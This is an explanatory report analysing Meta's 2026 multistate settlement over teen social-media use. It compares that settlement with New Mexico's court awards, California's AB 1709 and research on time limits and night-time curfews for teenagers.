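New Mexico's two awards come to about $450 for each of its 2.1 million residents. The settlement guarantees its signatories only about $42 per resident, spread over ten years. If all 51 signatories had won as much per resident as New Mexico, Meta would owe them around $128 billion.

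New Mexico did less well on changes to the apps. *Meta's threat to quit New Mexico* (Gioino, 2026) lists the state's main demands, and the table compares them with the judge's order and the settlement.

| New Mexico's demand | What the judge ordered | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|---|
| A cap of 90 hours a month | The same, for Facebook and Instagram combined | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts the limit |
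| No push notifications during school and sleep hours | None from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days or from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., with exceptions such as messages from connected users | Similar muting by default, and both apps lock from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| No autoplay or infinite scroll | Refused | Autoplay stays on unless a teenager or parent turns it off |
| Recommendations that do not aim for engagement | Refused | A feed without personalisation, as an option |
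| No messages from adults the teenager is not connected to | Granted | Restrictions on adults whose behaviour looks suspicious |
| A guardian's account linked to every minor's | Refused, along with other strict age checks | Parental supervision, which is voluntary |
| A monitor paid by Meta for at least five years | Refused, but Meta must report to the court twice a year | An auditor paid by Meta for five years |

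Torrez is right about both gaps. Judge Biedscheid banned romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with under-18s, while the settlement does not cover chatbots. He also ordered Meta to ban adults who sexually exploit children after a single offence, and to have a person review reports of such exploitation within 48 hours. New Mexico's case dealt much more with sexual predators than the Oakland case did, which partly explains the difference. But the other states had almost three weeks after the ruling to ask for the same terms before they settled.

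In other respects the settlement is stricter. New Mexico's monthly cap averages three hours a day, compared with two under the settlement, and the judge ordered no night block. But his cap is harder to avoid, because the order does not let parents lift it and makes no exception for messaging. At trial, an expert cited Meta's data showing that the heaviest 1% of New Mexico's teenage users spent at least 290 minutes a day on Facebook. At that rate, a teenager would reach the cap on the 19th day of the month and might be unable to message friends until the next month.

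On compulsive use, the judge wrote that he was "in large measure, adopting Meta's proposals". He also largely adopted Meta's plan for age checks, though he called it "far from ideal or sufficient". He thought the federal children's privacy law prevented him from ordering Meta to collect personal data from children, even to check their ages. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) still lists "rigorous age verification" among the state's gains, though a note on the same page says the court did not order hard age checks.

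An appeal could delay even these gains. After Meta said it would appeal, Torrez predicted the process could take "months, if not years", according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). He planned to ask the judge to make Meta pay in the meantime. Under the order, the five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, a guarantee that it will pay if it loses. Such bonds usually suspend a judgment.

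The settlement's terms, by contrast, are already binding. A teenager in Denver should have a two-hour limit by next spring, while one in Albuquerque may still be waiting for the appeal to end.

### The $25 billion privacy penalty

New Mexico's other case concerned Cambridge Analytica, which had obtained data from as many as 87 million Facebook users. The state sued in 2021, accusing Facebook of misleading New Mexicans about who could see their data and about how it handled hate speech and misinformation. In September 2026 a jury found that 26 of the 29 statements it considered were misleading.

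The jury multiplied the 26 statements by the number of people in New Mexico who might have seen or heard them, and arrived at 43,899,725 violations. State law allows up to $5,000 for each, or about $219.5 billion in total. Hendricks (2026) explains in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that on 21 October Judge Francis Mathew ruled that the facts justified the maximum, then reduced the total to $25 billion. KultureGeek's *Les 25 milliards contre Meta testent les limites du calcul par violation* gives the rate as $575 per violation, which comes to $25,242,341,875.

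The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had proposed a cap of $3.45 billion. Mathew cited the involvement of senior executives and the length of the deception, more than 11 years. After the scandal, Facebook had promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but according to the order, it notified them about two apps out of thousands.

Almost the whole penalty depends on how the jury counted violations. If each statement were a single violation, the maximum would be $130,000, which would be far too low for a company that can mislead a million people with one post. But the jury's method assumes that the statements reached everyone who could have seen them. That comes to nearly 1.7 million people per statement, more than the roughly 1.4 million active Facebook users that KultureGeek reports for the state in 2020. The jury may have included people who could have read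 the statements elsewhere, since one appeared in a *Washington Post* article by Mark Zuckerberg.

Meta's lawyer told the court that the jury had not found that any New Mexican saw the statements or was harmed by them, according to International Business Times Australia's *Meta Hit With Record $25 Billion Penalty in New Mexico*. Meta also argues that such a large fine would violate the state and federal constitutions. It has promised to appeal, and KRWG's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports that the company could get the number of violations reduced. Torrez expects the appeal to take three or four years.

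Delay could be expensive for Meta, because the penalty accrues interest at 15% a year, or $3.75 billion. That is about three times the settlement's guaranteed yearly payment to all 51 signatories. If Meta appealed for four years and lost, it could owe roughly $40 billion. None of the money would go to the users Facebook misled, because New Mexico's constitution reserves these penalties for school construction and other capital projects.

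The states that settled gave up similar claims for about $459 million. Cyprus Mail's *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion in Facebook privacy case* (2026) says six states shared this money, while Hendricks says it went to 46 states and two territories. Both may be partly right if six states had already sued and the others gave up unfiled claims. The larger number fits better with South Dakota's announced share, which seems to include some of this money, and with California's absence from this part of the deal.

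If Hendricks is right, these states are getting about $2 per resident, compared with almost $12,000 in New Mexico. Even the $3.45 billion cap that Meta proposed for New Mexico alone is more than seven times what it is paying all the others combined. This makes the privacy part of the settlement look like a poor deal, although the states signed it a month before the New Mexico verdict. They might also have lost at trial, or won under laws with lower penalties. Any state that had not already sued might have missed the deadline to sue, since the scandal had been public for eight years.

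### Florida and Texas

Florida helped lead the investigation that led to the states' case, but its attorney general, James Uthmeier, refused the joint deal. He mainly objected to the amount, writing on X that the "payouts are peanuts" compared with the harm, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. He promised to hold Meta accountable, and Florida intends to take its own case to trial.

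Pennsylvania's guaranteed share is $516 million, or about $40 per resident. At that rate, Florida turned down roughly $900 million. It could easily win more than that from a jury, as New Mexico did with a much smaller population. But it will have neither the money nor a court order protecting its teenagers until it wins and survives an appeal.

Texas also stayed out of the joint deal, but it settled separately rather than hold out for a trial. Its settlement has similar terms for teenagers and, judging by Meta's published totals, could bring the state between $1.3 billion and $1.5 billion, or $42 to $48 per resident. That is less than the $56 per resident that Pennsylvania could receive if Meta's rivals meet all the conditions. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, kept control of the state's agreement but doesn't seem to have won more per resident.

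### What child-safety groups wanted

Few of the critics thought the states should have rejected the deal, and three who said it was not enough also praised it. The advocacy group Fairplay called the night block the most significant change anyone had yet forced on Meta. Julie Scelfo, who founded Mothers Against Media Addiction, said the settlement was "great news to wake up to". Common Sense Media's *Statement on Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement* (2026) described the product changes as "excellent".

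Fairplay mainly objects that teenagers will still get a personalised feed by default. It argues that Meta's recommendations lead children to harmful material and connect them with predators. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal also leaves infinite scroll in place. Autoplay stays on by default too.

A trial might not have changed any of this. Biedscheid agreed that these features contribute to addictive or problematic use, but refused to restrict them, partly because of free speech law and Section 230. He also thought it unfair to restrict Meta while its competitors kept the same features.

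Meta could have agreed to changes that a judge could not order. For example, a company can switch off its own autoplay without raising any free speech problem. The states either didn't insist on this or traded it for something else, so the critics have a fair point about the settlement.

Meetali Jain, who directs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, objects that the deal relies too much on parents to police their children. Her objection holds for autoplay and the feed, where a parent has to step in if the teenager doesn't, but less so for the daily limit and night block, which apply even if parents do nothing.

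Arturo Béjar, the former Meta employee who testified in Oakland, warned parents not to treat the settlement as an "all clear". He wants Meta to have "effectiveness obligations", a duty to produce substantially better results than its earlier safety measures did. The agreement sets targets for the accuracy of age checks and for how fast Meta answers teenagers' reports, but Meta could meet both without reducing the number of teenagers who come to harm.

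The settlement lets teenagers send direct messages all night, and critics such as Torrez worry about the adults who might write to them. But a total ban on messages at night would also cut teenagers off from their friends and families. New Mexico's rule addresses the danger more precisely by stopping adults from messaging teenagers they are not connected to. Meta could have accepted that rule and still allowed messaging at all hours.

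The time limits can also lapse after five years unless Meta's rivals adopt stricter ones. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that children will not be fully protected until the rules are permanent and cover every platform, which only Congress can achieve. The order New Mexico won from Biedscheid also lasts five years and binds only Meta.

Phillip Yannella, a privacy lawyer at Blank Rome, defended the deal as a set of steps in the right direction "that weren't there yesterday". Victoria Hinks, whose 16-year-old daughter died by suicide, was outside the Oakland courthouse when the deal was announced. She said she was satisfied with the terms "as long as they enforce it properly".

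### The payments and Meta's income

Fairplay also argues that the payments are too small to change how Meta treats young people. Scelfo pointed out that the whole settlement is worth about 1% of Meta's market value.

The annual payments are also small. Meta's revenue was $201 billion in 2025, and its profit was about $60 billion, according to Fortune (2026). A guaranteed instalment of $1.21 billion is 0.6% of that revenue and 2% of that profit, or about a week's worth. If Meta's rivals met all the conditions, the average annual payment would rise to $1.71 billion, or ten days' profit. Teleamazonas' *El año negro de Meta* (2026) reports that Meta made $52.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, even after charging most of the settlement's cost against its earnings.

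New Mexico's $25 billion privacy penalty, by comparison, equals about five months of Meta's 2025 profit. Yet Meta's shares rose 2% after the judge announced it. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, thought the penalty was unlikely to affect Meta's value and expected the company to keep appealing and drag the cases out. Investors apparently doubt that Meta will pay anything close to the full amount.

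The payments alone probably won't deter Meta, but the settlement could also reduce its revenue. If teenagers spend less time on Instagram, Meta will show them fewer ads and may lose some of them as adult users. That could cost Meta more than $1.21 billion a year, or much less if most parents lift the limits. A fine should ideally exceed what a company gained from its misconduct, but the Oakland trial ended before the judge could decide how much Meta had earned from teenagers' heavy use.

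### The lawsuits that continue

The settlement also does not limit what Meta may have to pay other plaintiffs. Individuals and school districts kept their claims, and more than 1,300 districts are suing social media companies for creating a public nuisance, according to *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026). The districts want damages and changes to the apps.

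Biedscheid's ruling could help these districts because it accepted the same kind of claim and relied heavily on evidence from schools, though it does not bind courts elsewhere. A New Mexico education official testified that when superintendents complained about social media, they typically meant Instagram. An assistant principal described students checking social media throughout lessons and a girl who hid in the bathroom because someone was sexually exploiting her.

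Districts that win may find it easier to get money for counselling than to get changes to the apps. Other judges could share Biedscheid's doubts about ordering an end to infinite scroll, and Meta would probably appeal any large award.

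## The case against making such rules by settlement

Some critics would object to the settlement no matter how much Meta paid, because they don't think a company and a group of attorneys general should decide between themselves how millions of teenagers use the internet.

### Paying states to pursue a company's rivals

Meta will pay the states about $5 billion more if its competitors accept similar rules. Daphne Keller, a scholar of internet law, calls this additional payment a "bounty" and has found no precedent for a company paying officials to impose rules on its rivals.

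The agreement's wording supports her description. Under a clause quoted by the digital rights group EFF, a state that "fails to achieve" the condition within ten years forfeits the money, and Meta keeps it. The wording therefore treats the behaviour of YouTube, TikTok and Snap as something a state must achieve. Each state can also earn its share separately, the Daily Journal reported, so an attorney general who gets the rules adopted in their own state does not have to wait for the other 50. A state that succeeds late loses little, because its next payment includes every instalment it has missed.

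TikTok's settlement instead pays Alabama more if other attorneys general settle with TikTok. Keller thinks this takes companies' use of government power further still.

Alabama signed both the Meta and TikTok agreements. Alabama Daily News reports that the state could receive $167.9 million from Meta, of which $50.6 million depends on what Meta's rivals do. With TikTok's payments included, Alabama is sure of roughly $234 million and could collect about as much again, depending on what other companies and other states do.

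The bonus could influence decisions that should depend on the evidence. For example, an attorney general might find that YouTube could protect teenagers best by restricting only Shorts, its short videos. But that remedy might not count as equivalent to Meta's, in which case the state would lose its bonus by accepting it. Joseph McNally, a lawyer, called Meta's clause "strategic" in the Daily Journal and said it encourages attorneys general to hold TikTok and YouTube to the same standards.

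The states can reply that they were pursuing these companies anyway. Many had sued TikTok before Meta offered anyone a bonus. They also stand to gain more from the companies they sue than from the bonus. Alabama got $116.2 million from TikTok up front, more than twice what Meta would add over ten years. The bonus is therefore more likely to affect the terms a state demands than its decision to sue.

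Keller's claim about precedent also needs qualifying, because the 1998 tobacco settlement gave states a financial reason to regulate cigarette makers that had not signed. But those companies did not have to adopt the signatories' advertising limits, and the states' incentive was to avoid losing money rather than to earn a bonus.

### Antitrust law and conflicts of interest

Antitrust law usually bars competitors from agreeing on when to close. In 1992 a federal appeals court largely upheld a ruling against Detroit car dealers who had jointly cut their showroom hours. If Meta, TikTok and YouTube had privately agreed to shut teenagers out at 10 p.m., they would have risked a similar case, even if they had done it for the teenagers' good.

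Going through the states probably protects Meta from antitrust liability. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that companies do not violate antitrust law by asking the government to act against their competitors, even when their motive is purely selfish. The Ninth Circuit rejected an antitrust challenge to the tobacco settlement in 2007, partly on this ground. The Supreme Court has also refused to make an exception when officials are accused of conspiring with a company, and it has left bribery to other laws.

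Bribery law doesn't fit well either, because Meta's money goes to the states, not to the attorneys general personally, and the terms are public. A more relevant question is whether officials can enforce the law fairly when their government profits from the result. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed a federal agency to recover its costs from the child labour penalties it imposed, because no official gained personally and the financial incentive was remote. But the Court said a financial interest could raise serious constitutional questions in other cases.

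YouTube could raise such a question if a state sued it, pointing out that the state's reward would come from YouTube's competitor. YouTube would probably lose, since $50.6 million over ten years is tiny compared with Alabama's budget. Keller's objection is therefore stronger as a policy argument than as a way to overturn the deal. A state legislature that agreed with her could forbid its attorney general from accepting such clauses.

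### Who decides what teenagers can see

Meta already hid some sexual content, drug-related posts and dangerous stunts from teenagers before it settled. EFF is concerned that these choices are now part of a court judgment that any signatory can enforce. It fears that an attorney general could use this power to press Meta to hide posts about sexuality, reproductive health or abortion medication.

The clauses don't mention any of those subjects. They define "Age Inappropriate Content" as "content prohibited by Meta's Community Standards" on a list of topics that includes nudity, self-harm, graphic violence, gambling and restricted goods. "Age Inappropriate Accounts" covers accounts that "regularly share" content in some of these categories or have unsuitable names, photos or bios.

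EFF bases its fear on how Meta has applied its standards. Meta has used its rule on restricted goods to justify removing information about abortion medication. It has also applied its nudity rule inconsistently to posts about breast cancer, ovulation and testicular self-examination. Several signatories, including Alabama and Tennessee, ban nearly all abortions. One of their attorneys general could argue that a clinic's posts about abortion pills break Meta's rule on restricted goods, and that its whole account should be off limits to teenagers.

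EFF supports its reading by quoting a clause that lets a state take legal action "without delay" if it believes there is "a threat to the health or safety of the public". But the clause begins by setting aside two earlier parts of the agreement, so it seems to be an emergency exception to the normal procedure. The exception is still broad, because it depends on what the state believes.

The definitions also limit an attorney general more than EFF suggests. One refers to what parents, experts and teenagers generally consider inappropriate, which could mean almost anything, but its next sentence ties the term to Meta's standards. A state would have to persuade a court that Meta had failed to apply those standards, and could not substitute its own. The definitions don't specify whether those are the standards as they stood in August or as Meta later revises them. If Meta can revise them, it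 could respond to a dispute over abortion pills by adding a clear exception for medical information.

EFF's argument about pressure on Meta is stronger. A state's threat to sue could lead Meta to hide a few health posts from teenagers even if the state would lose, because hiding them costs Meta very little and a court fight costs much more. None of the clauses EFF quotes penalises Meta for hiding too much. EFF also warned on the day of the settlement that states could use the data in criminal investigations. If they could, a teenager might hesitate to look up abortion on Instagram.

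Teenagers also have speech rights. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2011, when it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. EFF objects to the time limits on the same principle, because teenagers use Instagram for research and activism as well as entertainment, and some work during the hours when the apps are available. It would prefer to give users of every age tools to set their own limits.

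This argument is weaker against the time limits than against the content rules. The two-hour limit applies whatever a teenager is reading, and courts are usually more willing to accept restrictions that don't depend on content. A parent can also lift the limit, though that doesn't help much when the teenager is hiding something from that parent.

### Did Meta really agree?

One reply to EFF is that Meta consented to the settlement. The First Amendment limits only the government, so a company can restrict its own app as much as it likes.

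Jeff Kosseff, a legal scholar, rejects this reply. He calls the settlement "jawboning", the term for officials pressing a company to restrict speech that they could not lawfully restrict themselves. In *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal* (2026), he relies on a 2024 case in which the National Rifle Association accused New York's financial regulator of threatening companies that did business with the NRA. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may try to persuade but may not use state power to suppress speech they dislike. Meta had warned that it could owe $1.4 trillion, and Kosseff doubts that anyone facing such a sum chooses freely.

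The gun group's case is not very similar to Meta's. New York's regulator allegedly threatened insurers to punish the gun group for its political views. The states sued Meta over its own conduct, and a judge had found enough evidence for a trial. Every defendant who settles faces the threat of losing, so if that threat alone made an agreement coercive, few settlements with a government would survive.

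Kosseff's best example is the rule that hides like counts from teenagers by default. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked a similar rule in a California law, finding that it was "not the least restrictive way" to protect minors' mental health. The following year, California got Meta to accept such a rule in a settlement.

Kosseff also argues that Meta cannot give up its users' rights. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that a consent judgment can go further than a court could have after a trial, which helps the states. But it added that the parties cannot dispose of the claims of people who did not agree, which supports Kosseff's argument because no teenager signed this settlement.

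A teenager who sued would first have to show that the states had caused the restriction. That would be hard if Meta had hidden a post, because it might have done so anyway under its existing rules. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a case by social media users who could not show that federal officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts. A teenager locked out after two hours should find it easier to show that the states were responsible, since Meta did not impose that limit until they demanded it. Keller expects that the Meta and TikTok agreements could both lead to major First Amendment cases.

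### Could a legislature have made these rules?

Keller sees settlements as a "work-around" for states whose legislatures could not constitutionally pass the same rules. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has published two analyses by Clay Calvert that discuss the deal. The longer one, *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), calls the deal groundbreaking. In the shorter one, published in September, Calvert lists the criticism that a statute imposing some of the terms would violate the First Amendment. Another is "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning that a company has used a lawsuit to shape regulation in its own favour.

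Calvert describes the settlement as a ten-year experiment that leaves Meta comfortable while the attorneys general celebrate. The technology newsletter Platformer argues that teenagers' night-time notifications "ought to be a matter for Congress, not the social media cartel".

But legislatures might have been able to do this. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted much of an order blocking California's children's design code, including the part that makes companies estimate users' ages, according to CNA's *US appeals court voids much of injunction*. SB 976, the California law that contained the blocked rule on like counts, also forbids platforms to give minors personalised feeds without a parent's consent. On 5 August Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to block the provisions on feeds, finding that Meta, TikTok and YouTube had not shown that these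 provisions were likely to violate the First Amendment.

Judge Edward Davila reasoned that the ranking systems behind personalised feeds express no message of their own, PPC Land reports. A 2024 Supreme Court decision protects platforms' choices about what to show, but it left open the question of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Davila turned the companies down again on 21 August, refusing to pause the California law, according to *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* (Field, 2026). Five days later, the states settled with Meta on terms that leave the personalised feed on by default.

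His ruling is preliminary, and the Ninth Circuit will probably hear arguments in the case next spring. Still, the ruling weakens the claim that only a settlement could have produced such rules. California's legislature had already gone further on feeds than the attorneys general did.

### California's stricter law

The legislature went further again with Assembly Bill 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, fifteen days after the settlement, as part of a package of 13 laws. It bans platforms from offering personalised feeds, autoplay or other addictive features to anyone under 16 if such features are a significant part of the service.

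The law defines an addictive feed as one that recommends or ranks posts using a person's history, profile or other lasting information about the user or device. Infobae's *California prohibirá desde 2027 los feeds personalizados y la reproducción automática* (2026) notes that the definition excludes private messages and searches that are not permanently linked to the user. The attorney general can add other addictive features by regulation.

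| | Meta's settlement | AB 1709 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages covered | 13 to 17 | Under 16 |
| Personalised feed | On by default, with a plain feed as an option | Banned |
| Autoplay | On unless a teenager or parent turns it off | Banned |
| Time limits | Two hours a day and a night block | None |
| What a parent can permit | More time and night-time use | None of the banned features |
| Who can enforce it | The participating governments | California's attorney general and local public prosecutors |
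| How long it lasts | Five or ten years | Until the state repeals it or a court strikes it down |

Under-16s can keep their accounts if the platform removes the banned features. The fine is up to $25,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $50,000 for an intentional one. An intentional violation affecting 100,000 children could cost a platform $5 billion, about as much as the settlement's whole contingent payment.

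Meta, Google and TikTok are suing to block the law. Meta argues that California is trying to "appoint the State as the editor, curator and controller of online speech" (Los Angeles Times, *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children*, 2026). It also argues that it would have to delete minors' accounts unless it changed how it presents content (Silberling, *Meta, Google, and TikTok sue California AG over teen social media law*).

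TikTok bases much of its case on parents. Its lawyers describe a mother who has linked her account to her 15-year-old's, set a 30-minute daily limit and decided that a personalised feed of musicians and science teachers suits her daughter. SB 976 would let her allow that feed, but AB 1709 would not. This is probably the companies' most sympathetic argument, and AB 1709 does differ here from the settlement, which lets parents lift the time limits.

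Meta also has commercial reasons for treating the settlement and AB 1709 differently. Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, observe that the settlement leaves Meta's core recommendation business largely intact. It also ended a trial and released Meta from the states' claims. AB 1709 gives the company nothing in return for changing the feed that keeps people on its apps.

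The privacy group EPIC argues in *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* that the companies are repeating arguments they lost in August, when a judge rejected the claim that such feeds are protected speech. EPIC has a stake in that ruling, which cited its brief throughout. The ruling doesn't settle the new case, because AB 1709 removes the parental consent that SB 976 allowed.

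No court had ruled on AB 1709 by early December. On 3 December, California's lawyers told a federal judge that the state would not voluntarily delay the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and that the companies had waited too long to sue (Atkins, 2026, *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits*).

EFF also opposes AB 1709, calling it a "functional ban" on social media for under-16s. So EFF would not be satisfied if a legislature passed the settlement's rules, although that would address much of Keller's complaint about private deals.

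### Congress and the court's review

Defenders of the settlement can say the states had little choice, because Congress has not passed comprehensive rules on platform design. Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls* (2026) describes states and private plaintiffs turning to the courts for this reason. IAPP credits the settlement with speeding up protections that lawmakers "long sought but could not require".

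The attorneys general have not simply been waiting for Congress, however. This year 44 of them opposed the KIDS Act, a House bill on children's online safety. Many evidently prefer no federal law to one they consider bad. The advocacy group Tech Oversight, in *44 AGs Oppose the House's Industry-Written KIDS Act*, says the industry wrote the bill.

Unlike a settlement, a law can bind every company at once. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, argues that legislation could also have a more permanent effect. Still, the settlement doesn't stop legislatures from acting, as California showed within weeks. Most attorneys general are also elected, so voters can remove one who makes a poor bargain.

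Consent judgments are also ordinary practice. Governments have used them for decades to end cases over pollution, discrimination and monopolies, and courts in the Ninth Circuit presume them valid if the parties negotiated at arm's length. Judge Gonzalez Rogers questioned the lawyers in open court and called the deal "an excellent way to resolve these issues".

But her review was a weak check on the problems that Keller and EFF raise. She approved the agreement the day she received it, before anyone outside the case had a real chance to respond. The joint motion posted by the Oregon Department of Justice gives the parties' reasons in about two pages. It does not discuss the First Amendment or mention that part of the money depends on Meta's competitors, although she found that clause in the agreement and asked about it.

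When the US Justice Department settles a civil antitrust case, federal law normally requires it to publish the proposed judgment, accept public comments for 60 days and respond to them. The judge must then decide whether the deal is in the public interest. No such rule applied in Oakland, but the judge could have invited comments anyway. Waiting 60 days would have moved the deadline for the time limits from February 2027 to April, a short delay for rules that will last at least five years.

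## Whether the limits help teenagers

The limits will help teenagers only if they change teenagers' behavior in ways that improve their sleep, mood or schoolwork. Reminders have barely reduced the time teenagers spend on social media, but a lock should do better. Less use late at night probably means more sleep. The evidence on mood is weaker. Most experiments show small benefits or none, and few included anyone under 18.

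### Reminders, requests and locks

TikTok tested a prompt that appeared after 60 minutes on teenagers, and it hardly reduced their use. Their average fell by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents described in OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024). The figures come from Kentucky's lawsuit against the company. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that the lawsuit also alleges TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the feature cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, so the company seems to have wanted a prompt that most teenagers would ignore.

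This suggests that the notices Meta must show after every 15 minutes, which teenagers can dismiss too, may not help much. Prompts can work on people who want them. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied 280 users of one sec, an app that makes people wait a few seconds before a distracting app opens, and found that they gave up on about a third of their attempts to open one. But these users had installed one sec themselves, while Meta's notices will go to every teenager.

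Asking people to cut back achieves little either. Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues at Carleton University ran four experiments with more than 870 young adults, asking some to limit their social media use to 30 or 60 minutes a day and others to carry on as usual. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first three, which had 644 participants under 30 and lasted four weeks each. Participants started at nearly three hours a day. Screenshots of their iPhones' usage records showed that those with a 30-minute limit on their top three apps cut their use by only about 12 to 29 minutes. Most went over the limit even when the researchers reminded them every day, and their mental health did not improve.

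Under the settlement, Instagram will lock after two hours whether or not the teenager wants to stop, and few parents may bother to lift the limit. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on by the end of 2022. If that is still roughly true, the limit will stay in place for most teenagers.

People also tend to leave protective settings alone. *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026) reports a randomised trial by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, in which adults and two groups of teenagers (13 to 15 and 16 to 17) started with safer profile settings. Most people in each age group kept them. The trial did not test a lock that interrupts a teenager halfway through a video, which more teenagers will want to get around.

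Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), a British government study, is the closest thing to a test of strict limits on teenagers. The research company conducted 309 interviews with 13- to 17-year-olds and their parents, then had the families try one of three restrictions during May 2026 or carry on as usual. One group limited each app to 15 minutes a day, another blocked social media from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and a third deleted the apps.

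The 15-minute limit had the lowest compliance of the three. It cut off conversations and led to frequent arguments with parents, and many teenagers switched to old phones, tablets and laptops to avoid it. Some said it made them use their time more deliberately. Meta's limit should cause less trouble because it is eight times as long and exempts messages. It is also harder to avoid by switching devices, since Meta counts time per account, not per device.

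Savanta's study can't show how well any restriction works. Families were grouped partly by preference, some switched to an easier restriction, and all the results come from what they told interviewers. The trial month also included a school holiday.

### How many teenagers would lose time, and how much

The daily limit only affects teenagers who would otherwise spend more than two hours on Instagram and Facebook. One figure from the New Mexico trial allows a rough estimate of how many do: the heaviest 1% of that state's teenage users spent at least 290 minutes a day on Facebook. Suppose that the same figure holds for the two apps combined in every settling state, and that the number of teenagers falls off at a steady rate as daily use rises (an exponential distribution). If average use is *m* minutes a day, the share of users above *t* minutes is

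$$P(T > t) = e^{-t/m}$$

For 1% of users to be above 290 minutes, *m* has to be 63 minutes. The share above 120 minutes is then $e^{-120/63}$, or 15%. In this kind of distribution, people above any threshold exceed it by *m* minutes on average, so the 15% would lose about an hour a day. The average loss across all teenage users would be 9 minutes a day.

Actual use may be more uneven, with most teenagers using the apps briefly and a few using them for most of the evening. A lognormal distribution, which has a longer tail, can fit the same 1% figure with a median of 28 minutes. The table shows both distributions and includes the one-hour limit that would apply if Meta's rivals joined. The one-hour rows assume a teenager uses only one of the two apps.

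| Limit and assumed pattern of use | Share of users affected | Average daily loss for those affected | Average daily loss across all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours, exponential | 15% | 63 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Two hours, lognormal | 7% | 86 minutes | 6 minutes |
| One hour, exponential | 39% | 63 minutes | 24 minutes |
| One hour, lognormal | 23% | 63 minutes | 14 minutes |

The settling states have roughly 10.5 million teenage Instagram users, if Pew's figure of 61% holds there. The two-hour limit would therefore affect about 0.8 million to 1.6 million of them on an average day, and more would reach it occasionally. But some of the time in the New Mexico figure may have been spent on messages or long videos, which don't count towards the limit, and some parents will switch the limit off.

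These numbers could easily be wrong by half, but under either assumption, most teenagers would lose no time on an ordinary day and a minority would lose an hour or more. The average loss is smaller than the cuts in Bradley and Howard's experiments, which did not improve mental health. If the daily limit helps anyone, it will be the heaviest users, who would lose much more time than the participants in those experiments gave up.

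### Night blocks and sleep

South Korea tried a similar curfew nationwide. From 2011 it barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., the same hours as Meta's first-stage block, using a system that cut players off at midnight (*Current Status of Internet Gaming Disorder (IGD) in Japan*). *Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight* (Lee, Kim and Hong, 2017) compared teenagers covered by the law with slightly older ones and found that it lengthened sleep by about a minute and a half a night. Some children logged in with a parent's identity number, and the law left out most mobile games just as they were becoming popular. South Korea dropped the curfew at the start of 2022.

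China set stricter limits in November 2019, restricting minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days and barring them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* draws on more than seven billion hours of play from 2.4 billion player profiles. The researchers found no reduction in heavy play after the rules took effect. A profile was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week as before, a difference they considered too small to be meaningful.

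The sample is enormous, but the data don't separate minors from adults, so the study could miss a real drop among teenagers. China also tightened the rules in 2021, to three hours a week, and large game companies began checking more players' identities with face scans. A year later, a Chinese industry body reported that three-quarters of minors were playing for less than three hours a week. It had a strong incentive to tell the government that the policy was working, but the claim is plausible because a limit with an identity check is much harder to evade.

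Both cases suggest that a curfew's effect depends on how well the company knows who is a child. They offer less evidence on whether teenagers sleep better once they put the phone down. In *Altering Adolescents' Pre-Bedtime Phone Use to Achieve Better Sleep Health*, Bartel, Scheeren and Gradisar (2019) asked 63 teenagers aged 14 to 18 to stop using their phones an hour before bed for a week. Compared with the week before, the teenagers stopped using their phones 80 minutes earlier, turned off the lights 17 minutes earlier and slept 21 minutes longer. That is a useful gain, but the study had no separate control group, and only about a quarter of the teenagers invited agreed to take part.

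In Savanta's study, families who tried the night-time curfew reported the most consistent improvements in sleep. They also found it the easiest restriction to enforce and were the most likely to keep it afterwards. Many teenagers moved their scrolling to earlier in the evening or to just after 7 a.m., so the curfew did little to reduce their total use, though that matters less if the aim is better sleep.

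The main problem with applying these results to Meta is that the British curfew began at 9 p.m., while the first-stage block begins at midnight. By then, a 14-year-old with school the next day should have been asleep for a couple of hours. The block won't affect a teenager who scrolls from 10:30 until 11:45. Common Sense Media tracked about 200 American 11- to 17-year-olds for a 2023 report and found that 59% used their phones between midnight and 5 a.m. on school nights, for a median of 20 minutes. Some of that time went on music, games and YouTube, which Meta's block doesn't cover.

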